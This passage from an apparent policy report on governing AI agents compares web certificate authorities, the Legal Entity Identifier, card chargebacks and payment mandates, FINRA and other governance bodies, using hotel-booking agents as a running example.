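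Earthsight is a critic of the industry, and the FSC sees its own system very differently. But the accusation about vetoes is plausible, because a rule that protects each chamber from being outvoted also lets each chamber block change. The decision on plantations is harder to explain this way. If it followed the normal procedure, industry couldn't have outvoted the environmental and social chambers, so they must have agreed to it too. Industry may have persuaded them or worn them down.

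The value of a veto depends on the rule already in force. Suppose a new body for agents had three chambers, each with a veto, and search companies held one of them. There is no limit on hotel holds today, so the companies could block any proposed limit indefinitely. If the body instead started with a limit of one hold per traveller, the other chambers could use their vetoes to keep it. The founders' choice of starting rules could therefore matter more than the division of votes.

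### The founders who gave themselves seats

In 2014 ICANN, the World Economic Forum and the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee tried to set up a body that would produce the solutions the Internet Governance Forum didn't. They named it the NETmundial Initiative, after a well-received meeting in São Paulo that April. They planned a council of 25 seats and would choose 20 of its members from volunteers in four sectors and five regions. Domain Incite reported that the other five seats would be permanent, three of them for the organisers.

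The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that had endorsed the results of the April meeting, refused to join. In its statement of 16 November, the Internet Society (2014) said the plan had worried various stakeholders. It objected that the way the initiative was being formed did not seem consistent with its own principles, as CircleID (2014) reported. About two weeks later, after many complaints, the organisers gave up their permanent seats. The Register's *ICANN and co U-turn on permanent seats for 'net 'UN Security Council'* (2014) described the retreat as an attempt to save the project.

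The organisers' power to choose 20 of the 25 members might have given them control, though their own three seats would not have. Giving up those permanent seats did not by itself remove that power. If a few large AI developers founded a body to oversee agents and picked its consumer representatives, the public would have good reason to distrust it, even if everyone they picked was excellent. The developers would do better to let consumer groups choose their own representatives.

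### Incident teams after the Morris worm

Some cooperation doesn't need a council. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted large parts of the Internet, and nobody coordinated the response. According to Komaitis, a new CERT Coordination Center then began handling such incidents but never became a world authority. Separate teams formed around particular networks, industries and countries. In 1990 they gained a common organisation, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), through which government, commercial and academic teams still exchange information.

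A hole in one network threatened the others, so these teams all wanted to close it and didn't need power over one another. Likewise, each of the forty companies that used the compromised hotel-comparison tool would have wanted the thief's account number as soon as anyone had it. With a team in each company and a common channel between them, they could have shared it within minutes.

The four hotel holds are different because the search company already knows about them and profits from them. A channel for sharing warnings would give it no reason to report them.

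### A network or a global overseer

In September 2026 more than 30 countries, most of them European, signed a call for stronger controls on the most advanced AI, led by the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway. The signatories want compulsory testing before release, independent evaluation and incident reporting. They also propose exploring a new international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene governments when AI passes certain levels of capability.

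Komaitis considers the controls essential but has doubts about the institution. He would rather build up testing institutes in many countries and connect them, as the incident teams did. A researcher in Nairobi may notice a risk involving local languages that an evaluator in Silicon Valley misses. To use one another's results, the institutes would need common standards, safe ways to share sensitive findings, and accreditation to show that they can handle powerful systems. Komaitis wants to prevent any one party from controlling the knowledge needed to govern AI, but he doesn't think every party needs an equal seat.

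Komaitis concedes that AI is "far more concentrated" than the Internet, with a few companies controlling much of the computing power, money and expertise. He thinks this makes independent institutes more urgent, since governments otherwise depend on the companies they are trying to regulate. But it also weakens the comparison with the Internet. An AI developer that turns away an institute in Nairobi can still sell its model, whereas a network that ignored the Internet's common standards would have cut itself off from all the others. Komaitis says his network needs access to models, but if a company refuses, only a government with power over that company can insist, and for most institutes that would be a foreign government.

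The Internet's history supports this objection. Lynn concluded in 2002 that a private body relying on voluntary cooperation was unlikely to coordinate anything globally without significant government support. ICANN's early success owed much to the single root zone and US government backing, so it was less bottom-up than the comparison suggests.

Concentration of AI development could even favour a global overseer, which would have only a few developers to inspect. In 2001, Bildt's committee considered whether an organisation of governments could do ICANN's work, and decided that it would not involve the people who build and run the system in the same way. A global AI overseer could have the same weakness, and it would also give companies and powerful states a single body to win over.

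Komaitis's network is better suited to agents than to the models inside them. Thousands of companies deploy agents, and OpenClaw users run them at home. An institute in Nairobi could test the booking and banking agents that people in Kenya use, often as an ordinary customer without special access to the underlying model.

Such a network would still be open to the criticisms that ICANN has faced. Lynn complained that ICANN depended on fees from a few companies that also had major influence over its budget. Testing institutes that depended on developers' fees would have the same problem. A company would have to win over several institutes instead of one, but this is little protection if they all share the same funders or tests.

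Lynn also thought that ICANN had kept adding procedures at the expense of speed. Its bylaws now require at least 21 days' public notice before the board adopts a policy with major effects. That wait is reasonable for a limit on hotel holds, but far too long when responding to a compromised tool. ICANN makes some allowance for emergencies. It normally may not run a registry in competition with others, but it may take whatever steps are necessary if a registry collapses and threatens the Internet's stability.

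Weak enforcement is harder to fix. Incident teams can only issue warnings, and testing institutes can only publish their findings. ICANN has more power over the companies that sell domain names, because they need its contract to stay in business. The FSC has less power than ICANN because a timber company can switch to another certification scheme. A body for agents could remove a search company from its register, but this would hurt the company only if hotels and booking platforms refused unregistered agents. The body would depend on those hotels and platforms to enforce a limit on holds, however it divided its votes.

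## Web certificates and company identifiers

Web browsers already check who issued a website's credentials. When Ana opens a hotel's website, her browser checks its certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name. If the browser's maker doesn't accept the company that issued the certificate, she sees a full-page warning instead of the site. Most businesses want to avoid that warning, so they get their certificates from issuers that browsers accept.

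Banks and regulators use the Legal Entity Identifier, a code that distinguishes one company from another, for a similar purpose. Software makers enforce the web certificate system, while public authorities oversee the company codes.

### One certificate from request to expiry

Suppose the hotel owns the domain hotel.example and wants a certificate for it.

1. The hotel's server creates a private key and a public key. It sends the public key and the domain name to a certificate authority, a company or non-profit organisation that issues certificates.
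2. The authority replies with a random code. The hotel publishes the code at hotel.example, and the authority looks it up there, which shows that the applicant controls the domain.
3. The authority submits the details to public logs that anyone can search. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp. This arrangement is known as Certificate Transparency.
4. The authority signs the certificate, with the timestamps attached, and sends it to the hotel.
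5. When Ana visits, her browser checks the name, the expiry date, the timestamps and the signature. It also makes the server prove that it holds the private key.
6. The browser then looks for the authority in its root store, the list of authorities that its maker accepts. If the authority is there, the page opens.
7. The certificate expires after some months, and the hotel has to get a new one.

Meanwhile, an outside auditor examines the authority every year, usually at the authority's expense, and the browser makers receive the report.

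The hotel can use the logs to discover a false certificate issued in its name, but the logs don't prevent one from being issued. Agent Name Service borrows this combination of domain names, certificates and logs.

The system's main weakness is that any accepted authority can issue a certificate for any domain, so the hotel can choose a careful authority and still be harmed by another's carelessness. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, put the number of authorities on a browser's list at about 600 in 2011. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious break-in each year, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one break-in in a given year would be 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%.

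### Votes in the Forum and power outside it

Certificate authorities and browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum. Its *Bylaws* describe a voluntary gathering with "no regulatory or industry powers". Voting members either issue certificates or make browsers and other software that relies on them, and a company that does both has to pick one side. To pass, a proposal needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes and at least 50% plus one of the browser side's votes, not counting abstentions. Outsiders, including associate members (ICANN has been one), can take part in discussions but can't vote. Owning or visiting a website doesn't give someone a vote.

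Formally, browser makers and certificate issuers can each block the other's proposals. In 2019 Google, Apple, Mozilla (the maker of Firefox) and one issuer, Let's Encrypt, backed a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate from about two years to one, so that a stolen or mistaken certificate would stop working sooner. The issuers rejected it by 20 votes to 11, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019). It needed 21 of those 31 votes to pass.

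Opponents had serious reasons for objecting. Chris Bailey (2019) explained in *Ballot SC22* that Entrust, an American certificate authority, had voted no because nobody had provided a full security analysis and because customers disliked the idea. In a poll by DigiCert, another authority, 81% of the customers who answered opposed it, and 70% replaced their certificates without any automation.

In February 2020 Apple imposed the shorter limit anyway, announcing that its devices would reject any certificate issued from 1 September that was valid for more than 398 days, as DigiCert's Dean Coclin (2020) reported in *One Year Public Trust SSL Certificates*. Entrust's *Apple announces 398 day maximum certificate lifetime* (2020) warned that Apple might also stop trusting the root certificate of an authority that broke the rule, which would affect every certificate issued under that root. In *Upcoming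 limits on trusted certificates*, Adriano Santoni (2020) asked Apple to state publicly that it would treat longer certificates as a policy violation, since its announcement didn't make this clear.

The issuers' veto had little effect because they could hardly sell certificates that failed on every iPhone. Issuers later came to support shorter certificate lifetimes. In an April 2025 ballot, 25 of the 30 issuers that took part voted for a schedule of further cuts (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*). SSL.com's *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020* lists the next limits as 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029.

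Browser makers therefore decide what their own software accepts, and no vote in the Forum can take that power away. A certificate authority has no comparable way to punish a browser maker. Browser makers may also influence who can vote. One amendment to the bylaws, which the certificate authority OISTE supported, required an authority to be trusted in the latest software of at least one member on the browser side. Under that rule, an authority that every browser maker had dropped would lose its vote as well as its business.

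This power can also involve a conflict of interest, because Google both makes a browser and issues certificates. If Chrome removes a rival authority, that authority has reason to ask whether Google's role as an issuer influenced the decision. The public record of each case is some protection, because other browser makers and outside experts can check the reasons for the decision.

### DigiNotar, 2011

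DigiNotar issued certificates for websites and for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), written for the Dutch security company Fox-IT, reconstructs the 2011 attack on DigiNotar. An intruder entered the network on 17 June and produced the first false certificate on 10 July. On 19 July DigiNotar got a routine test working again that compared the certificates issued with the company's records, and they didn't match. The staff revoked the false certificates they knew of and hired a security firm. By the end of July they thought they had contained the problem, and they had not told customers or the authorities.

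They had missed a certificate that covered Google's sites. An attacker used it for weeks to intercept traffic meant for Google, which may have exposed users' email and passwords. The traffic came from 298,140 Internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran. The address count is only a rough guide to the number of people affected, since several people can share one address.

On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google help forum that Chrome was showing him a warning. This was seven weeks after the first false certificate was issued and 40 days after DigiNotar itself discovered the problem. Chrome warned him because it made an extra check on certificates for Google's sites, a protection that customers of an ordinary bank would not have had.

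DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, but it couldn't list all the other certificates the intruder had created. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and found that the intruder had tampered with the records, so there might have been more. The only safe course was to reject all of DigiNotar's certificates. The Dutch government withdrew its trust on 3 September, and most browser makers did the same if they hadn't already. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

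DigiNotar's parent company, VASCO (2011), estimated its own loss at $3.3–4.8 million, excluding any claims against it. Dutch ministries, lawyers and notaries had to replace their certificates through no fault of their own. The Iranian users probably lost the most, since their email had been exposed and DigiNotar's bankruptcy could not undo that.

DigiNotar had passed an independent audit every year. ENISA notes that it nevertheless had no antivirus protection and used weak administrator passwords.

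### Symantec, 2017 to 2018

Engineers at Google developed Certificate Transparency in the years after 2011, and it let outsiders notice problems with certificates. On 19 January 2017 an outside researcher reported several suspicious certificates from Symantec, an American security company that owned some of the best-known certificate brands. His report appears in *Symantec*, an entry that Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla opened in Mozilla's public bug tracker. He had found four certificates for example.com, issued in July 2016, and ICANN, which owns that name, told him it had not authorised them. Other certificates gave the organisation's name as "test" and its location as "test", Korea.

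The example.com certificates had already been revoked and were no longer dangerous, but they mattered because they led to CrossCert, a Korean partner that could issue certificates under Symantec's name. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* lists 127 confirmed cases of CrossCert issuing certificates improperly. Some CrossCert employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's system, and Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides.

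Symantec had relied on audits to supervise its four partners. CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, and Symantec didn't notice until 2017. Another partner had used an unlicensed auditor. Audits are also of little use if nobody acts on the findings. In 2015, auditors had reported some of Symantec's own failings, including test certificates for domains it didn't own, and Mozilla admits that it raised no objection at the time.

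Browser makers could not stop trusting Symantec at once without breaking a large part of the web. ENISA had suggested in 2011 that the biggest authorities might be too large to fail. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a gradual removal. Chrome would reject Symantec's oldest certificates from April 2018 and the rest from October 2018, 21 months after the researcher's report. *Symantec Legacy PKI*, a page from Chromium, the project behind Chrome, describes the removal as a joint effort by several browser makers.

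Website owners had to get new certificates, some of them twice. Symantec left the business on favorable terms, agreeing to sell its certificate business to DigiCert for about $950 million and roughly 30% of DigiCert's shares (Symantec, 2017). Damage to the business's reputation may have lowered the price, but customers still had to do much of the work of fixing the problem.

### Entrust, 2024

Entrust's fault was small by comparison. It sold extended validation certificates, for which an authority checks the company's identity as well as its control of the domain. In March 2024 Ryan Dickson, who works on Chrome according to The Stack's *Google to block sites using Entrust certificates in bombshell move*, pointed out that these certificates lacked the required web address for Entrust's statement of its practices. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) puts the number of faulty certificates at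 about 26,668.

At first, Entrust kept issuing the affected certificates and declined to revoke the old ones. It argued that the rules were ambiguous, that the omission did not affect security, and that replacing so many certificates would harm customers. It also proposed changing the rule. It reversed its position after heavy criticism, but by 1 May it had revoked only 55% of the certificates, although the deadline was five days.

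The slow replacement mattered even though Entrust was probably right that the missing address endangered nobody. An authority that needs months to replace harmless certificates will also need months to replace dangerous ones, and its customers will be just as reluctant to cooperate. In a letter about the case, Mozilla (2024) called the original incidents relatively minor and said the poor response had made them worse. Entrust had promised faster action after similar incidents in 2020.

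In the public discussion of that letter, one participant said that a certificate authority's main duty is to the people who use the web, not to its paying customers. Another replied that the authority's shareholders might disagree. The same conflict could arise at any company that certifies agents for a fee.

In June 2024, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust that autumn. In September, Google moved the cut-off to 11 November. Apple and Mozilla chose later dates in November, according to DigiCert, a competitor hoping to win Entrust's customers. TechRadar's *Google Chrome is dropping support for a key privacy system* reported that Entrust said it was disappointed and still committed to the business.

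This was a milder sanction than Symantec's. Existing certificates kept working until they expired, so website owners could wait until their next renewal to change authority. The logs made such a cut-off practical. Because an authority can put a false date on a certificate, Chrome could rely instead on timestamps signed by the log operators, whose signatures the authority can't forge.

### A code for every company

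The Legal Entity Identifier came out of the 2008 financial crisis. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, other banks and regulators struggled to work out who had lent what to whom, because Lehman was a group of many separate companies and each bank recorded them under its own names and codes. The G20 governments later backed a single worldwide code for each legal entity.

The system has three levels. A committee of public authorities from many countries oversees the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a Swiss non-profit founded in 2014. GLEIF accredits local issuers and checks the quality of their data. A company applies to one of these issuers, which compares the application with official business records and assigns a 20-character code. The code leads to a free public entry that lists the company's legal name, its address and any parent companies it reports.

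The code has spread mainly because regulators require it. Since 2018, for example, European investment firms have had to obtain a client company's code before making many kinds of trade for it. Well over two million legal entities now have one. Coverage is highest among companies that deal in financial markets and much lower among small businesses that don't, such as family hotels.

A company has to renew its entry every year by paying a fee and confirming that the details are still right. If it doesn't, the entry stays in the database but is marked as lapsed. A substantial share of entries have lapsed. Many companies need a code to make their first trade and have little reason to keep paying afterwards. A lapsed entry may still be correct, but nobody has checked it recently, and the company may have moved or changed owners.

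A company's LEI is public, so quoting it does not prove who you are. GLEIF therefore introduced a digitally signed version, the verifiable LEI. GLEIF signs a credential for an approved issuer, the issuer signs one for a company, and authorised people at the company can then receive credentials for their roles. Anyone checking a credential can trace the signatures back to GLEIF.

The same method could extend to software. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) includes GLEIF among the organisations prompted by AI agents to build verifiable trust, because identifying an agent doesn't establish its authority. In Ana's case, the search company could present its signed code and sign a credential for the agent that books her room. The hotel would then know which registered company answers for the agent, and could look up who owns that company. A fraudster could still register a shell company,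 but this would leave more of a trail than registering a new domain name.

### What could work for agents

The two systems divide the work in similar ways, and a system for agents could copy much of the division.

| | Web certificates | Legal Entity Identifier | Possible version for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Certificate authority | Accredited local issuer | Company that verifies deployers |
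| Who supervises the issuer | Auditors and browser makers | GLEIF, under public authorities | Auditors, with a public body above them |
| Relying party | Browser, on behalf of its user | Banks, trading firms and regulators | Hotels and booking platforms |
| Public record | Logs of certificates | Database of companies | Log of deployers' credentials |
| Who can remove an issuer | Each browser maker, from its own list | GLEIF | Large platforms, each from its own list |

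Separating the issuer from the auditor is sensible, but in the three certificate cases a Gmail user, an outside researcher and an employee of a browser maker raised the public alarm. Audits may have prevented other failures that never became famous, but a system for agents should also let outsiders inspect what issuers do. The log would have to be selective. Listing every credential issued in the search company's name would let the company spot a forgery, but also listing every permission Ana gave her agent would publish her travel plans.

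The threat of removal works on the web because a few browser makers reach nearly everyone and because website owners can switch to another authority, so removing one doesn't close the sites that used it. Agents would need the same choice of issuers. They have no exact counterpart to the browser, since each hotel can set its own policy. A few large booking platforms might come close, but they would then hold the kind of power Apple used in 2020, and some of them compete with the companies whose agents they would judge.

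### Where the comparison breaks down

A certificate verifies its holder's name but not the holder's conduct. In all three cases, browser makers punished an authority for how it issued certificates or handled its mistakes, not for what websites did with the certificates. The search company that held four rooms could therefore keep its certificate and its company code.

Agents also change faster than these systems do. An audit covers a past period, while a deployer may change an agent's instructions several times a day. Even the 47-day certificates planned for 2029 would last far too long for an agent that spends money. At 72,000 euros a day, the agent in the earlier example could misspend almost 3.4 million euros before such a certificate expired. A more practical arrangement would give the company a long-lived credential and let it sign credentials for its agents that last only minutes or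 hours. The hotel would then depend on the company to guard its signing key and keep track of its own agents.

Finally, most people aren't companies. A sole trader can get a Legal Entity Identifier for her business, but Ana can't get one as a private person booking a weekend away. If she runs OpenClaw on her laptop, no registered firm can vouch for her agent. A hotel that accepted only agents with company codes would push her towards using a large company's agent, or back to giving her own agent her password.

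## Card payments and self-regulation of brokers

Ana can't get a company code, but she probably has a payment card. Hotels around the world will accept it without knowing who she is, and she can use it at a hotel she has never heard of without much fear of losing her money. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard make this possible by deciding in advance who pays when a purchase goes wrong. American stockbrokers are another precedent. They must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that can fine or expel them and that answers to a government regulator.

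### One disputed payment

Suppose Ana pays a hotel 500 euros in advance by card and arrives to find that it has no booking for her.

1. **Payment.** The hotel had sent her card details to its own bank, which forwarded them through the card network to Ana's bank for approval. The hotel received 500 euros less fees. Part of those fees, called interchange, went to Ana's bank.
2. **Complaint.** The hotel refuses a refund, so Ana tells her bank that she never got the room.
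3. **Chargeback.** Her bank files a chargeback, a demand to reverse the payment under the network's rules. The network moves 500 euros from the hotel's bank to Ana's bank, which credits her account.
4. **Recovery.** The hotel's bank takes the money from the hotel.
5. **Reply.** The hotel can accept the loss or send evidence, such as a record showing that Ana came on the wrong date.
6. **Decision.** If the two banks still disagree, the network decides the case, and the losing side usually pays a fee.

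If the hotel has gone out of business, its bank bears the loss. If the bank earns 2.50 euros on a payment of this size, one unrecovered chargeback cancels its earnings on 200 payments. The bank therefore has good reason to investigate a hotel before signing it up, and to hold back some of the hotel's takings if complaints increase. Ana benefits from these checks without knowing which bank made them.

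Chargebacks also reduce how sure she needs to be about the unfamiliar search agent. Without them, she risked 500 euros to save 20, so she needed to be 96.2% sure that the agent would behave well. Suppose a chargeback recovers the money nine times in ten, and filing one takes effort she values at 20 euros. Her expected loss from a bad deal is then 0.1 × 500 + 20 = 70 euros, and the probability she needs falls to 70 / (70 + 20), or about 78%. She can reasonably deal with many more strangers, even if they are no more honest than before.

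### Loss caps and security rules

In the United States, the law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. For a lost or stolen debit card, the limit is $50 if the holder reports the loss within two business days of discovering it, and $500 after that. A holder who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose much more. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, stresses in *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) that these protections depend on telling the bank in time. European Union law sets a limit of 50 euros for a lost or stolen card, unless the holder was dishonest or grossly negligent.

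Card networks require banks to make their merchants follow a common security standard, which covers matters such as how to store card numbers. Each bank writes this duty into its contracts with merchants, and a merchant that ignores it risks penalties or losing the ability to take cards.

The networks have also used liability rules to spread new technology. American cards relied on magnetic stripes, which thieves could copy, for years after other countries had adopted chips. In October 2015 the networks began holding the card's issuer or the merchant, whichever had not adopted chips, liable for most counterfeit fraud in shops. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for passwordless login, treats the American delay in adopting chips as a warning in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). A similar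 rule for agents could make a hotel pay if it accepted a booking without checking the agent's credentials, and make the agent's deployer pay if it had supplied none.

### What merchants pay

Visa and Mastercard interchange fees in the United States rose from $25.6 billion in 2009 to $118.8 billion in 2025, according to a merchants' group quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Visa, Mastercard US$38 billion swipe fee settlement wins U.S. judge’s approval* (2026). Some of that increase came from more spending by card. The average fee was 2.36%, or $11.80 on a $500 booking.

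Under the "Honor All Cards" rule, a shop that accepts one of a network's credit cards has to accept them all, including premium cards that cost it more. The rule helps Ana, who can count on her card working. Pattison and colleagues want something similar for agents, a strong presumption that services will admit them. But a rule that stops merchants from refusing also weakens their bargaining position on fees.

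In 2005, merchants sued Visa, Mastercard and banks, accusing them of conspiring to break competition law. A judge rejected a $30 billion settlement in 2024 as too small. Another judge, Brian Cogan, gave preliminary approval to a revised version in June 2026. It would cut the average fee by 0.1 percentage points for five years and cap fees on standard consumer cards at 1.25% for eight years. It would also let merchants refuse whole categories of cards, such as premium cards, though not based on which bank issued the card.

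Cogan heard the request for final approval on 16 November 2026 and ended the hearing without a decision, according to Radar Digital's *Visa and Mastercard back US$ 38 billion settlement*. The court had received more than a thousand objections, including Walmart's, and the case could go to trial in 2027 if he refuses approval. The $38 billion figure is a forecast of merchants' savings by 2031 from economists the plaintiffs hired. The 0.1-point cut would save a hotel 50 cents on a $500 booking. Unlike this settlement, an earlier one pays damages, and by 30 June its administrator had paid out $418.9 million and still held $5.17 billion, as Dautner (2026) reported in *Visa-mastercard payouts inch forward*.

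Two other cases are unfinished. In 2025 a British tribunal found that the networks' default interchange fees broke competition law, but in March 2026 the Court of Appeal allowed Visa and Mastercard to appeal on all grounds, according to One Essex Court's *Court of Appeal grants Mastercard and Visa permission to appeal*. The US government accuses Visa of illegally shutting out competitors to its debit network, which handles more than 60% of American debit transactions. A judge refused to dismiss that case in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Visa Bid to Throw Out US Antitrust Case Denied as ‘Premature’* (2025). It has no trial date, but Payments Dive expects a trial in 2028.

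Whether shoppers end up paying these fees is disputed. The economists in the American case predicted that the settlement would bring $224 billion in total benefits, some of it to consumers. But the British tribunal ruled in February 2026 that merchants had mostly absorbed the fees instead of raising prices, with three narrow exceptions in the sectors it studied (Stephenson Harwood, *CAT rules merchants bear the brunt of MIFs*, 2026). If that holds for hotels, they pay for most of Ana's protection.

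Cardholders have no vote on the card networks' rules. Visa and Mastercard answer to their shareholders, and their direct customers are banks. Bloomberg Law's *Visa Escapes Federal Damages Claims From Cardholders, Merchants* (2025) reports that cardholders who sued Visa over its debit network may seek a court order to change its conduct but not federal damages. Much of cardholders' protection comes from legislation, and users of an agent network with the same structure would need legislation to protect them too.

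### What a signed purchase mandate contains

The card industry is now adapting this system to agents. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop standards for purchases made by agents, starting from Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a format for proving what a user approved. The alliance says that company representatives chair both the payments group (Visa and Mastercard) and a second group on how agents prove their identity (CVS Health, Google and OpenAI).

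AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase into two signed credentials. A checkout mandate covers what to buy, and a payment mandate covers how to pay. If Ana is present, she approves the exact purchase. If she isn't, she signs "open" mandates that set limits and contain her agent's public key. The agent later fills in the details and signs "closed" mandates with its own key. For a hotel room, they might contain the following:

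| | Limits Ana signs in advance | Details her agent signs |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One hotel room, Friday to Sunday | A particular room, as described in the hotel's signed offer |
| Seller | Any of five named hotels | One of those hotels |
| Price | Up to 540 euros | 480 euros |
| Card | Her credit card | The same card |
| Payment date | By Friday noon | Today |
| Link between the mandates | The payment limits apply only to this checkout mandate | A fingerprint of the hotel's offer |

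Ana must approve the limits on a screen generated by ordinary software, because a language model might misstate them. Ordinary software must also check the purchase against those limits. The hotel checks the limits on the item and Ana's card provider checks the limits on payment, so the hotel needn't learn that she would have paid 540 euros.

For repeated purchases, AP2's *Payment Mandate* adds a total budget. The draft has unresolved problems. For instance, it defines a price limit as a whole number of cents, but its example is 100.50, which one program might read as about $100 and another as about $1.

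A larger gap is that this version doesn't cover an agent passing its mandate to another agent. Ana's personal agent could book a room itself, but it would need another kind of credential to hire the search agent. AP2 also leaves open how banks should use the mandates to settle a dispute. Merchants may not have the evidence either, since Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services, says most records of consent still don't reach them automatically.

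### The wrong room within the limits

Suppose Ana asks for a quiet weekend and her agent books a non-refundable room beside a motorway for 480 euros. Her mandate is genuine, the price is within the limit, and the hotel provides the room it sold. No thief is involved, so the caps on fraud losses may not help her.

American debit rules generally treat a payment as authorised if the customer gave her card to someone who then overspent, unless she had told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as such a person. A bankers' association has warned that the legal protection may not extend to agents, according to Evotek's *Navigating Agentic Commerce*.

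Credit-card rules let a buyer dispute a charge when the seller did not deliver what was agreed. The law firm Goodwin warns in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) that a buyer who merely dislikes her AI agent's choice has an incentive to claim this happened. If her dispute succeeds, the seller usually bears the loss, and too many chargebacks can lead to penalties or the end of its card contract. Goodwin notes that large sellers can shift this risk to the agent's platform by contract, but small ones may lack the bargaining power.

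The loss may therefore fall on Ana or the hotel, depending on how she words her complaint, even though the agent's deployer made the mistake. A chargeback between two banks doesn't reach the deployer. David Tilbury of the law firm Pinsent Masons says there is no guidance on how to allocate liability when an agent misinterprets an instruction. An industry representative says in Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026) that companies are negotiating liability deal by deal. In *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong*, FBT Gibbons considers treating such cases as fraud, user error, defective product design or a new category, and suggests that the parties settle the question in their contracts for now.

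American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?*. American Express issues many of its own cards as well as running the network, so it can make this promise without persuading thousands of banks to agree. It will still have to distinguish agents' errors from purchases that customers later regret.

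Mandates could help decide who pays in these cases. If a purchase broke a signed limit, the party that should have checked the limit ought to pay. If Ana had asked for quiet and the agent ignored her, the deployer should pay, and if she never mentioned noise, she should. Applying the last two rules requires a reliable record of her full request, including the price limit. The networks would also need contracts with deployers to collect from them. Registering agents, which American Express already requires for its guarantee, is one way to get those contracts.

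### How FINRA polices brokers

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members. The law generally requires firms that trade securities for the public to join. Individual brokers must pass exams and background checks. FINRA inspects firms, visits the riskier ones more often, and fines those that break its rules. For example, the online broker Tastytrade will pay $850,000 to settle claims that it failed to properly review how well it carried out customers' orders, according to Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution Rule Compliance*.

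Customers usually take their complaints to FINRA's arbitrators, because most brokerage contracts rule out going to court. Arbitrators can order a firm to compensate a customer, and FINRA can suspend a firm that doesn't pay. Suspension is little help if the firm has already closed, and some awards go unpaid.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. It can change or delete any FINRA rule and review FINRA's penalties, and a firm that loses at the SEC can go to a federal appeals court. FINRA's own board must have more public members than industry members. This gives outsiders more formal power than in the CA/Browser Forum, where they can speak but not vote.

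### Brokers who offend again

FINRA runs a free public database, BrokerCheck, that lists brokers' past jobs, customer disputes and penalties. Brokers keep the same identification number when they change firms, so they can't escape a bad record as easily as someone who registers a new AI agent.

The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used such records to study American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those had offended more than once. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of the advisers who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year.

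So the records contained useful warnings, and many employers hired these advisers anyway. The study counts some settled complaints as misconduct, though a firm may settle to avoid the cost of contesting a complaint. It also cannot show how much misconduct there would have been without FINRA. The records are incomplete because brokers can ask to have complaints removed, though FINRA made removal harder in 2023. Since 2022, FINRA has also been able to make firms with unusually bad records set money aside, much like the bonds that Blycha and colleagues propose for agents.

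### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

In 2019 FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. FINRA alleges that Alpine took more than $54.5 million from customers, according to Nicholson's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Alpine’s Challenge to FINRA’s Authority*. In March 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the firm to repay more than $2.3 million, stop the conduct and leave the industry. Alpine appealed within FINRA and also sued, arguing that a private body was using government power without the safeguards the Constitution requires.

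In April 2023, FINRA began an expedited proceeding to expel Alpine after concluding that the firm had violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times and charged over $4 million in unreasonable fees (AltsWire, *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*).

Expulsion effectively bars a firm from the American securities markets, as Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) explains. FINRA could therefore have closed Alpine before any government official reviewed the case. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC had to review the expulsion first. The three judges agreed on that point but split 2–1 on FINRA's wider authority, according to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. FINRA changed its rules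 so that a fast expulsion now waits for SEC review.

On 23 April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's remaining claims. She ruled that FINRA is a private body under sufficient SEC control, so the president doesn't have to appoint its officers. The claim that firms facing penalties are entitled to a jury trial has to go directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). One of Alpine's lawyers said the firm would appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

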